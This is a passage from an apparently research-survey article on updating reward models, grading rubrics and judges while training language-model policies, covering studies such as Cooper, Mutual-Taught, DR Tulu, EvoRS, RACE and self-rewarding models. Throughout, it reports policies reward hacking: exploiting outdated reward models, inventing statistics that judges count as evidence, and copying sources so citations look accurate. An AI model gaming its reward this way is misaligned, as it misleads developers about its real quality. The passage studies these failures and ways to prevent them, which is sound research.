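3. A new reward model trains on the labels.
4. A policy trains against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the gold score rose and then fell as usual, turning negative once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that divergence, and the reward model's scores were much closer to the gold model's. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every variant of the method Wolf and colleagues used.

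More data could explain part of this. In the best variant, each reward model trained on every label so far, so the fourth had 4,000 comparisons and the first had 1,000. But reward models that trained on just the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one. They had no more data than it did, so they must have benefited from labels on responses closer to the policy's current output. Discarding the older labels still lowered the gold score somewhat.

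Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of starting each round. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable, because each new reward model then trained a policy that had not yet learned to exploit an earlier one. Continuing from the latest policy was the least reliable. Those policies overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Long training had made their responses less varied, so a better reward model had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Blending the latest policy's weights with its weights from the start of the round gave steady improvement but did not recover the worst runs.

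Retraining the reward model therefore does not undo the harmful changes that training against the previous one made to the policy. Restarting the policy avoids those changes but also discards the useful ones, so the policy can improve only as much as a single round of training allows.

The process may also never settle on a reward model that stays the same when developers optimise a policy against it, label the results and retrain. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees it will if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning generally breaks that condition. Wolf and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.0001. Under the odds formula from the first section, if responses A and B started out equally likely, a reward model that preferred A by just 0.0005 would make a fully trained policy 148 times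 as likely to write A as B. A retrained reward model that preferred B by 0.0005 would reverse those odds. Each round can therefore push the policy towards responses that the previous labels didn't cover.

### A robot experiment with matched data

In most comparisons of this kind, the adapting reward model has also been trained on more data. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controls for this in an experiment with a robot arm. The reward model uses recent camera images to estimate the probability that the robot will complete its task. Its labels record only whether each attempt succeeded.

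The robot made 50 attempts, and the researchers used them to train first the reward model and then the policy. The improved policy made another 50 attempts, and they updated both models again. For comparison, they trained a fixed reward model once on all 100 attempts and used it to train the original policy, with the same total amount of training. They then tested each policy 50 times on each task:

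| Task | Successes before training | Fixed reward model | Adapting reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a carrot from a conveyor belt to a plate | 32 | 36 | 42 |
| Placing one shuttlecock on top of another | 30 | 39 | 43 |

The adapting reward model did better on both tasks, but neither difference is statistically significant. Across both tasks, it led to 85 successes out of 100, compared with 75, which is suggestive but could still be due to chance. Most of the advantage came in unfamiliar conditions, such as when the object was farther away than in the robot's demonstrations.

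The fixed reward model was also only partly out of date, because half of the attempts it was trained on came from the improved policy. The experiment therefore tests whether training in two stages works better than training in one on the same data. It doesn't measure the harm from a reward model trained without any of the improved policy's attempts, and that harm could be larger.

### Using a stored answer key

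The outcome of each robot attempt provided its label, since anyone can see whether a carrot is on a plate. For mathematics problems, people can provide an answer key before training starts. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used an answer key to keep a reward model up to date without collecting new labels.

Even with an answer key, training needs a way to check whether a response matches it. Hong and colleagues tested Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the reference answer, on 1,098 responses, half of them correct. The program accepted 360 responses, of which 345 were correct, so its *precision* was 96%. But it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct responses, a *recall* of 63%, often missing correct answers in an unusual format. When a rule like this supplies the reward, many correct responses receive no reward.

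Math-Verify's precision also depends on how often the policy is right, so its approval is least reliable on problems that the policy rarely solves. It accepted 15 of the 549 wrong responses, or 2.7%. If only one response in ten were correct and Math-Verify's error rates stayed the same, about 28% of the responses it accepted would be wrong.

Cooper combines this rule with a reward model that reads the problem, the reference answer and the response. Hong and colleagues first trained the reward model on 58,700 responses that the rule and a language model had labelled the same way. It was right on 89% of a test set, compared with 80% for the rule. During reinforcement learning, they updated it at every step:

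1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem.
2. The reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
3. The rule selects a response that it accepts as correct.
4. An assistant model rewrites that response so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the rule confirms that the new answer is wrong.
5. The reward model trains to score the original above the altered version.

The assistant was a copy of the starting policy, so it brought in no knowledge from a stronger model. Hong and colleagues tried the method on two small models and compared it with using either the rule or a fixed reward model alone. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

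| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The paper prints 54.93 and 38.91 for Qwen before training and with the fixed reward model, but its own scores for the five benchmarks average 54.6 and 29.2.)

With a fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy on one benchmark dropped suddenly around step 120, from 58% to below 52%, while its reward jumped to nearly 1. The policy had learned to produce responses to which the reward model wrongly gave high scores, even though the reward model had the correct answer as input. When Cooper updated the reward model alongside the policy, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

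So the more accurate grader was a much worse reward than the rule. The rule made more mistakes, but nearly all of them were rejections of correct answers. Those mistakes waste good responses and encourage a standard format, but they give the policy few ways to earn reward for a wrong answer.

Cooper's advantage over the rule alone was only about half a point on either model, which could easily be variation between training runs. A developer with an answer key could have got almost the same result by using the rule without a reward model. The method may be more useful where a rule can reliably identify some good responses but misses too many to serve as the reward. Cooper still needs a reference answer for every problem, because both the rule and the reward model use one.

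### Learning to judge steps from final answers

A reward model can learn to judge each step of a solution from an answer key that contains only final answers. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training two language models, a policy and a verifier. The policy writes a solution in several steps. The verifier marks each step as correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The policy earns a reward for reaching the right final answer, plus a smaller reward or penalty for each step based on the verifier's mark. The verifier earns a reward for writing in the required format and for giving an overall verdict that agrees with the answer key.

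The verifier gets better at marking steps, even though nobody labels them, because careful checking helps it reach the right verdict. The policy then gets more detailed feedback than the answer key alone could give, since it can learn which part of a failed solution was sound.

At first this didn't work, because most of the policy's early solutions were wrong and the verifier quickly learned to call every solution incorrect. If 90% of solutions are wrong, that verdict is right 90% of the time. The researchers fixed this by weighting correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency, so that the rarer kind counted more. With 16 correct solutions and 144 wrong ones, each correct solution would count three times as much as each wrong one.

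The method improved accuracy by an average of 25.5% over training on final answers alone, across three training algorithms and five competition-level benchmarks. The verifier started as a general model with 7 billion parameters, but it beat a specialised mathematics model ten times its size on the hardest problems in a test of finding faulty steps. Like Cooper, the method needs a known answer for every training problem. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of responses, checked against known answers, to train the policy itself as a judge.

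### Assuming that newer responses are better

Open-ended requests usually have no answer key. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, update the reward model without new outside labels. They reason that if training has improved the policy, its new response to a prompt is probably better than its old one, so they can label the new response as the preferred one.

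They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and an existing reward model of the same size. The procedure alternates between the two:

1. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The policy trains on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage.
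3. The researchers save several versions of the policy along the way and keep the one whose responses the reward model most often prefers to the old policy's. If it wins less than 60% of the time, they stop.
4. The old and new policies both respond to a fresh set of prompts, and each new response gets the label "better".
5. The researchers discard any pair in which the reward model strongly prefers the old response.
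6. The reward model trains on the remaining pairs, together with earlier pairs that it had labelled itself, and the cycle begins again.

Shi and colleagues tested the policy on two benchmarks that measure how often GPT-4 prefers its responses to those of a baseline model. In two rounds, the policy rose from 23.1% to 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, and from 20.6% to 38.4% on Arena-Hard. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2% and 34.7%, despite using more prompts to train the policy. Updating the reward model therefore seems to have helped, although it also led to Arena-Hard responses that were 19% longer than with a fixed reward model, and the Arena-Hard score doesn't correct for length. The policy's score on school mathematics fell from 75.2% to 70.7%, but the policy trained with a fixed reward model also got worse. The researchers attribute the decline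 to the training prompts.

The new labels contain useful information. When the reward model trained only on pairs it had labelled itself, the final policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) also train a reward model on its own labels, starting from a small human-labelled set. They finish training the reward model before the policy starts training, so the reward model does not follow the policy's changes.

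Retraining can reinforce a flaw in the reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates confident answers. The policy learns to sound more confident, and its new responses become the "better" half of each pair. Retraining on these pairs then strengthens the reward model's preference for confidence. Shi and colleagues protect against one such flaw, a preference for length, by choosing the shortest of the highly rated responses in step 2. Their method has no similar protection against flaws they didn't anticipate.

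They also tested what happens when training continues for longer, by dividing the policy's prompts into four smaller rounds:

| Round | How often the reward model preferred the new policy | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7 |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0 |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9 |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3 |

In the fourth round the policy got worse, so "newer is better" was no longer a reliable label. The reward model still scored the newer policy higher in most comparisons, but in fewer than the 60% required to continue, so the process stopped and the researchers kept the policy from round three. A 50% threshold would have let it continue. The check works when the reward model favors the new policy less often as quality falls. It would miss a collapse like the one in the Cooper experiments, where the fixed reward model's scores rose as the policy got worse.

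### Critics trained for a particular writer

A score measures how good a response is but doesn't show how to improve it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained a critic to give written advice instead. They first found that larger critics wrote advice that a judge model rated more highly, but the policy didn't follow it more closely or improve much more. They concluded that a critic should learn what advice its particular policy can use.

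In their method, the policy writes a response, the critic writes four different critiques of it, and the policy revises the response once for each critique. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, scores each critique and its revision on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the policy followed the advice, and whether that part of the response improved. GRPO uses the scores to update the critic. The policy then trains on pairs of an original response and a revision the judge preferred, so that it learns to write the improved version on the first try. Kim and colleagues repeated the cycle three times.

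Before training, the policy scored 72.33 on WritingBench, a test of writing ability. It scored 75.41 after training on revisions guided by an unmodified gpt-oss-120B critic, 75.96 with an 8-billion-parameter critic trained for this policy and then frozen, and 76.72 with one that continued to adapt. On 50 writing prompts, the majority of three annotators preferred the adapting critic's results 36 times and the frozen critic's 5 times.

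Kim and colleagues tested more directly how much it matters that a critic matches the policy it helps. They trained critics for three different policies, then used each to help the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The critic trained for that policy raised its score by 3.63 points. Critics trained for a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family and a 3-billion-parameter model from another family raised it by 2.75 and 2.29 points, respectively. Most, but not all, of the benefit therefore carried over when the critic had been trained for a different policy.

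This makes it plausible that a critic becomes less useful as its policy changes, but the comparison between the adapting and frozen critics can't prove it because the policy's training also differed. The policy trained with the adapting critic in three stages, each on revisions of its own latest responses, but with the frozen critic in one stage, on revisions of responses from before training. Fresher examples might have helped even with a frozen critic.

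Kim and colleagues updated the critic but kept the judge fixed throughout. If the policy had learned to write revisions that the judge overrated, the critic would have learned to recommend them. Kim and colleagues checked the judge against Claude Opus 4.8, which picked the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts, although the two could still make the same errors.

### Drift or competence?

These experiments mainly answer the drift argument. The clearest evidence is that the accuracy of Cooper's reward model on ordinary test responses stayed at around 89.7% throughout training. The updates still prevented a collapse, because they corrected how the model scored the unusual responses that the policy had begun to produce.

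The competence argument barely applies to most of these studies. Wolf and colleagues' gold model was right by definition, and Cooper and *RL Tango* had answer keys. The labels were about as good at the end of training as at the beginning, and retraining used them to keep the reward model from becoming outdated. If the labellers had shared a mistaken belief, fresh labels would have repeated it in every round.

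Some evidence suggests that a reward model can also become a better judge as it trains alongside the policy. *RL Tango*'s verifier learned to find faulty steps that nobody had marked. Shi and colleagues' reward model improved from 84.7% to 87.0% on a standard test of preference judgements, almost entirely because it got better at judging reasoning. This improvement carried over to a policy it had not trained with. Mistral-7B reached 46.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with the improved reward model, compared with 42.0% when trained with the original.

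But those AlpacaEval scores came from GPT-4, a much stronger model than either the policy or the reward model. The result shows that a weak judge can get closer to a stronger one without new labels, but not that it can detect improvements the stronger one would miss.

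## Can scoring criteria be rewritten while the model trains?

A rubric is a list of written criteria, so a person or a language model can see which one has stopped working and rewrite it before the next training step. Developers can't correct just the failed part of an outdated reward model in this way. They use rubrics mainly for open-ended work such as research reports, medical advice and stories, where no answer key exists and many different responses can be good. They often have a language model write a separate rubric for each request, because a report on a tram line and advice about a rash need very different criteria.

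### An invented example

Suppose a model is learning to write reports, and one request asks whether a city should build a tram line. The rubric gives 3 points for a clear recommendation, 4 for specific evidence and 3 for discussing costs. Partway through training, the model writes four reports:

| Report | Recommendation | Evidence | Costs | Score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with invented statistics | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10/10 | 1.67 |
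| B, with invented statistics | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7/10 | −0.33 |
| C, with statistics from a cited source | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7/10 | −0.33 |
| D, with no statistics | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6/10 | −1.00 |

Because the judge model counts invented statistics as evidence, training makes report A much more likely and treats reports B and C the same, even though only C is honest.

A second language model, the rubric writer, now compares the reports. It adds a criterion that deducts 4 points for any statistic without a source, and it drops the criterion about recommendations, which every report meets. The scores become 3/7, 0, 4/7 and 3/7, and the advantages become 0.33, −1.67, 1.00 and 0.33. Training now favours report C most. Report A keeps a small positive advantage because it discusses costs, and only a penalty above 5 points would make that advantage negative.

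Only the new criterion changed the advantages, because the old one added the same 3 points to every report. Dropping the old one makes room for another criterion, but the policy could then leave out recommendations without penalty. The new criterion works only if the judge can tell a real source from a made-up one, which may be impossible from the text of the report alone.

### Criteria from searches and rival answers

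Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, gave the rubric writer more to read. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to search the web and scientific papers, then write long reports with citations. Before training, they ran a web search on each question and had GPT-4.1 write initial criteria from the results. Those criteria stayed in the rubric throughout. Each training step then added others:

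1. The policy searches for information and writes several answers to a question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the search results behind them and the current rubric, then proposes new criteria. Some reward useful facts or strengths that the rubric had missed. Others penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word from a source to make the citations look accurate.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scores each answer on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and GRPO updates the policy.
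4. The system removes any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It keeps a limited number of the rest, choosing those with the largest standard deviation.

According to Shao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 performs poorly at this kind of research itself, but it has the advantage of seeing the results of several searches at once and being able to compare several answers. They say this creates a *generation–verification gap*, where a model can judge answers better than it can produce them. So a judge may be able to assess work beyond its own ability if it has information the writer lacked.

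In a comparison of fixed rubrics, a model that initially averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks of long reports scored 54.8 after 500 steps of training with one general grading instruction. Training instead with rubrics that a language model wrote from memory raised the average to 55.6, and rubrics based on a search raised it to 56.7.

Full training raised the average from 54.5 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. (The paper gives 53.9 for the starting model, but its own four scores average 54.5.) The evolving criteria account for only a small part of this gain. When Shao and colleagues kept the initial, well-informed criteria fixed throughout training, the average was at most 2 points lower. The gap did widen as training went on, which the drift argument predicts.

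Choosing criteria by how widely they spread the scores can also favor criteria that the judge marks at random. If the judge marks a yes-or-no criterion at random, the judge will pass about half the answers, and the standard deviation will be about 0.5, the highest possible. A sound criterion that seven of eight answers meet has a standard deviation of only 0.33, so the selection rule would rank the random one higher.

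Tests by other researchers suggest that the spread of scores is a poor guide on its own. When Li and colleagues applied the method to roleplay, its scores had more than twice the variance of those from their own system, EvoRS, but the resulting policy was slightly worse than one trained with fixed rubrics. On video scripts, Tian and colleagues got an average of 70.4 with the method and 72.0 with fixed rubrics. Both groups were adapting a rival method to creative tasks, where searching for facts helps less, so their results are weak evidence of how well it works for research reports.

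### Changing how the criteria are scored

Adding a criterion may not be enough if the scoring method hides its effect. Suppose the judge reads the whole rubric and gives each tram report a single score out of ten. A well-written report with invented statistics might lose one point for them and still outscore an accurate but less polished one. Li and colleagues therefore designed EvoRS to revise the scoring method as well as the criteria.

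EvoRS represents the reward as a graph. Some nodes score the response, each with its own criteria and method, such as an overall mark, a checklist or deductions for particular flaws. Other nodes combine those scores into the final reward. Every five training steps, an AI agent reviews the graph:

1. It examines recent responses and the score from each node, and looks for the cause of any failure. Bunched scores might mean that the criteria are too general, which calls for new criteria, or that the judge gives almost everything the same mark, which calls for a different scoring method.
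2. It proposes several small edits to the graph.
3. The current graph and each edited version score the same saved responses.
4. The system adopts the edit that best corrects the failure while preserving the scores of sound responses and the differences between responses to the same request. If no edit helps, the graph stays as it was.

Every version of the criteria scores the same responses, so a difference in scores must come from the edit, not from a change in the policy. The agent also records which edits worked.

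Li and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on writing and on roleplay, using a 27-billion-parameter judge. Three other models then scored the results, and these are the averages:

| Reward used in training | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric for the whole task | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| A fixed rubric for each request | 56.5 | 60.0 |
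| EvoRS, allowed to change only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS's final graph, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

On writing tasks, EvoRS gained 2.1 points over the starting policy, but the better of the two fixed rubrics was less than half a point behind. The gap was much larger on roleplay, where EvoRS gained 4.8 points and both fixed rubrics left the policy about a point worse than before training. Under the rubrics written for each request, two of the four aspects of roleplay improved and the other two declined. Li and colleagues think the policy was learning what the reward measured at the expense of what it missed.

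Auditors also counted the responses that showed known forms of reward hacking, without being told which method had produced them. On writing tasks, the share of such responses rose from 7.7% before training to about 14% with fixed rubrics, but fell to 6.5% with EvoRS. The agent that edited the graph never saw the audit's categories, so it could not have tailored its edits to them.

The fifth row of the table is evidence that timing matters. The final graph contained every repair the agent had made, but when the researchers used it from the first step, the policy achieved only about two-thirds of the gain in writing and ended up slightly worse at roleplay than before training. This is probably because many of the repairs addressed faults the policy did not yet have, while the graph lacked the simpler distinctions that would have helped the policy early on.

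### When should the rubric change?

Rewriting criteria takes time that could be spent training the policy. Chen and colleagues built RACE to decide when a rewrite is needed. It flags a rubric only when varied responses get nearly equal scores. A single 8-billion-parameter model both answers requests and writes the rubrics, and training alternates between the two tasks.

When RACE trains the model as the policy, it uses only groups of responses whose scores differ enough. It discards tied groups whose responses are nearly identical. When it attributes a tie to the rubric, it saves the group's highest- and lowest-scoring responses as training examples for rubric writing.

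RACE also tracks how many groups have high scores bunched together. When the running average passes a threshold, initially 40%, policy training pauses and rubric training begins. The model writes eight rubrics for a saved request, and a separate judge model scores the saved pair of responses under each one. If $m_{\text{old}}$ is the gap between the two scores under the old rubric, and $m$ the gap under a new one, the new rubric earns

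$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where "clip" limits the reward to between −1 and 1. Suppose the old rubric gave the two responses 0.92 and 0.90. A new rubric that gives them 0.80 and 0.77 earns 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, and one that gives them 0.80 and 0.60 earns the maximum of 1. A rubric that puts the second response ahead by 0.03 earns −0.6. Once the rubrics stop improving, policy training resumes. The policy phases lasted 27 steps on average in the first half of training and 21 in the second, which suggests that the scores saturated faster as the policy improved.

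This reward assumes that the old rubric ranked the two responses correctly. But RACE saved the pair because that rubric was separating responses badly, so its ranking is weak evidence of which response is better. Only about 5% of the pairs were as close as the one in the example, but the wider gaps also come from the old rubric's scores. RACE can therefore teach the model to sharpen distinctions that its rubrics already make, while penalising a new rubric that corrects a mistaken ranking.

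After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. A method that switched between the two jobs every 50 steps reached 71.3, and fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1 reached 71.0. RACE's score dropped to 71.4 when the researchers either set shorter target phases or aimed to withhold fewer groups, so its lead depends heavily on these settings. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so readers can't tell how much any of the methods improved it.

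The comparison included a conventional reward model, which scored 86.4% on a standard test of preference judgements, while RACE's rubrics scored only 49.2%. Yet the policy trained with the reward model averaged 63.5 on the eight benchmarks, the worst result. As in the Cooper experiments, a reward's accuracy on a fixed set of responses was a poor guide to how well it would train a policy.

### One checkpoint, two rubrics

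Two complete training runs can differ in many ways besides the rubric, so Tian and colleagues isolated the effect of a single revision using copies of the same policy. For each of three types of video script, they saved the policy when their system, RARE, first revised the rubric shared by all requests of that type. They then trained two copies for 20 steps, one with the old rubric and one with the revised rubric. Both copies started with the same weights, optimiser settings and random state, and trained on examples in the same order.

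The copies trained with the revised rubric scored higher at the end for all three script types. Their average lead grew from 0.12 points out of 100 after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20. This is the cleanest evidence that rewriting criteria can itself improve a policy, since little else differed between the copies. But the effect is small and comes from one pair of runs per script type. GPT-5.4 both revised the rubrics and scored the scripts, so part of the lead might reflect that model's biases.

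Over full training runs, revising a shared rubric in this way gained 1.1 points over keeping it fixed, while replacing saturated criteria in a separate rubric for each request gained almost 4 points. In the per-request version, GPT-5.4 replaces up to three criteria at a time, and the judge scores the same scripts on the new criteria before the policy updates. The replacements restored some difference in scores 78% of the time, and the process needed only 8% more calls to outside models than training with fixed rubrics.

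New criteria that penalised a flaw in the current scripts also led to a higher average (75.8) than those that rewarded a desirable quality (74.0). Tian and colleagues suggest that naming a flaw leaves the policy free to fix it in any way that suits the story.

Human judges generally thought the scripts had improved. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them, and three students judged each pair. The majority preferred the script from the changing rubric in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubric in 13. The other nine pairs were undecided.

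Dropping saturated criteria did not make the policy forget them, at least over two passes through the training data. New scripts scored against the dropped criteria averaged 94% of full marks after the first pass and 96% at the end. The policy might still forget a criterion in a longer run, or if that criterion conflicts with the new ones.

### Repairing a rubric before training

Developers could instead look for a rubric's weaknesses before the policy can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to attack and repair each rubric in up to seven rounds. An attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if it lowers the bad response's score and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

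In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the city's name gives the response full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the continent.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics by measuring how often GPT-4.1-mini, using them as a judge, gave the better of two responses a higher score. Accuracy across nine test sets averaged 70.1% with rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 77.1% after attack and repair. It was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response that contained them. The repaired rubrics also gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures when the researchers used them to train three small policies.

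The experiment compared only rubrics that stayed fixed during training, so it can't show whether repairing a rubric beforehand works as well as revising it along the way. The two approaches address different problems. An attacker can find loopholes before they do any damage, but it can't reliably predict what the policy will do after hundreds of training steps. Even a rubric with no loopholes can saturate once the policy learns to meet its criteria as intended. A developer could start with a repaired rubric and revise it as the policy changes.

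### A judge that does not learn

In every system that changes the criteria during training, another model still decides whether a response meets them, and the policy's progress does not improve that model:

| System | Policy | Who writes the criteria | Judge during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 8 billion parameters | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
| EvoRS | 4 billion | An agent that remembers past edits | Qwen3.5-27B |
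| RARE | 4 billion | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
| RACE | 8 billion | The policy itself | Qwen3-1.7B |
| EvoRubrics | 4 or 8 billion | A model trained alongside the policy | DeepSeek-V3.2 |

DR Tulu, EvoRS and RARE also take their new criteria from models that don't train with the policy, so the policy may simply be learning from a stronger model. Shao and colleagues tested this by replacing both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from. After 1,000 steps, the average score across the four benchmarks had risen from 54.5 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models, so a stronger judge wasn't essential. But the gain came almost entirely from one benchmark of scientific questions, which rose by 13 points, while the other three rose by less than 2 points each. The model had also learned from examples by GPT-5 before reinforcement learning began.

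In RACE and EvoRubrics, the rubric writer learns too. Ding and colleagues built EvoRubrics from one base model with two small sets of extra weights, one for answering and one for writing rubrics. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and the judge scores every answer against every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward has four equal parts:

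- how widely it spreads the scores;
- how varied its criteria are;
- how closely it resembles a rubric written in advance for the same question;
- how much the policy's answers improve, according to that earlier rubric, when the policy revises them with the new one as a guide.

The first part pushes the writer to find distinctions the policy has not yet learned. The last two anchor the writer to a standard that training cannot change.

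The smaller model trained on medical questions from the HealthBench benchmark. On the benchmark's hardest questions, it earned 22.5% of the available marks before training, 27.8% after training on the pre-written rubrics alone, and 36.6% after training with EvoRubrics. Freezing the rubric writer gave a worse result, so training the writer seems to have helped.

Ding and colleagues then removed the pre-written rubrics, leaving the writer to judge improvement by its own criteria. The policy still reached 34.0% on HealthBench, but it scored below the untrained model on the three other benchmarks. On a test of following instructions, it satisfied every requirement 34.5% of the time, compared with 47.8% before training and 53.9% with the pre-written rubrics as an anchor. Removing the anchor may not fully explain the decline, because training on the fixed pre-written rubrics lowered performance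 about as much. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model than the policy, scored every answer in training, even in the version without pre-written rubrics, which the paper describes as having no external supervision. It also scored the final tests. If DeepSeek-V3.2 has a bias, the policy could have learned to write answers that fit that bias, and the test results would not reveal this.

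Judges can fail in ways that new criteria won't fix. *MetaRubric* describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

To find out how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 responses that a judge had marked as correct and deleted everything needed to satisfy the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. When these models served as judges in training, the reward rose while the scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

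Clearer wording can help, such as "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". MetaRubric also has the judge score separately whether the response contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, and counts only the lowest score. It accepts a new wording only if the judge then agrees more closely with a set of reference judgements, which must come from another source.

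Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, instead check revisions to the software around an AI agent by measuring how well the agent performs a separate set of tasks. That works where success is easy to measure, but the success of a report on a tram line can't be measured until years after the city has decided.

### What this means for the competence argument

A new criterion can help by giving the judge an easier question, even though it doesn't make the judge more capable. Suppose a medical report compares the same patients before and after treatment. A judge with little statistical knowledge can't tell whether the report "uses a suitable test", but it can check whether the report "uses a paired test", which is designed for such data. The knowledge comes from whoever wrote the criterion. Yang and colleagues could therefore raise accuracy by seven percentage points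 without changing the judge.

A better judge can also apply the same criteria much more accurately. With RACE's rubrics, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge used to train the policy picked the better response 49.2% of the time. When Chen and colleagues gave the same rubrics to GPT-5.4, it picked the better response 65.7% of the time. The smaller judge was therefore missing distinctions that the criteria already described.

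Evolving rubrics are a better answer to the drift argument than to the competence argument. They can keep the reward informative for longer and bring the policy closer to the best work the judge can recognise with good criteria. Training the rubric writer doesn't remove that limit, because the writer's reward depends on the judge's scores. If the writer proposed a criterion that distinguished excellent work but the judge could not identify which responses met it, the criterion would earn little reward, and training would steer the writer towards other criteria.

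## Can a model serve as its own judge?

Using the policy as its own judge is one way to get a judge that improves during training. Training then changes the writing and the judging together, so the standard might rise as the writing improves. The judging might also get worse, and the model would have no way to detect the decline because it shares its judge's mistakes.

### The self-rewarding loop

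Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 70B, starting with two sets of human data. The first held 3,200 requests with human-written responses, and the second held 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. A model wrote the justifications and scores, but the researchers kept only the examples whose scores ranked responses in the same order as people had. Fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, M1.

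Each later round had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed chat model writes new requests.
2. The current model writes four responses to each request.
3. The same model scores each response three times, and the researchers average the scores. Its instructions offer one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, unless they tie.
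5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO and becomes the judge for the next round.

The paper counts the training of M1 as the first of three rounds, so the model trained on its own scores twice:

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with people on which of two responses is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

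The judging improved even though the last two rounds added no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following instructions to judge. But the 1,630 human judging examples helped far more, raising the model's agreement with people from 65.1% by 13.6 percentage points, compared with 3 points from the two rounds of self-training. The wording of the instructions also mattered, since agreement fell from 65.1% to 26.6% when the researchers gave the model without judging examples a different five-point scale.

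Responses more than doubled in length, which may explain some of the rise in wins, since judges often prefer longer ones. Blind comparisons on 50 requests also favoured the later models, although Yuan and colleagues did the judging themselves. Progress was weakest in mathematics and logical reasoning, and accuracy on school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between M1 and M3. The researchers concluded that their method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. They also used Claude 2, another company's model, to decide when to stop training in each round, which gave the loop some outside protection against overtraining.

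### Training the judging as well

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, note that self-rewarding can stall because judging improves more slowly than writing. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, address this by having the same model also act as a meta-judge, which assesses its judgements so that it can train on the better ones. This gives the model practice at judging, but if it overrates confident writing, it will probably also approve of judgements that do the same.

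URPO trains the judging against preferences from outside the model. Each batch of training data mixes three kinds of task:

- In maths and coding problems, the model earns a checkable reward.
- In ranking tasks, it scores several responses whose correct order is already known from human or AI preferences. Its reward is the number of pairs it puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total. With four responses there are six pairs, so five right and one wrong earns 4/6, or 0.67.
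- In open-ended requests, it writes eight responses and then scores all eight together. Those scores become the rewards.

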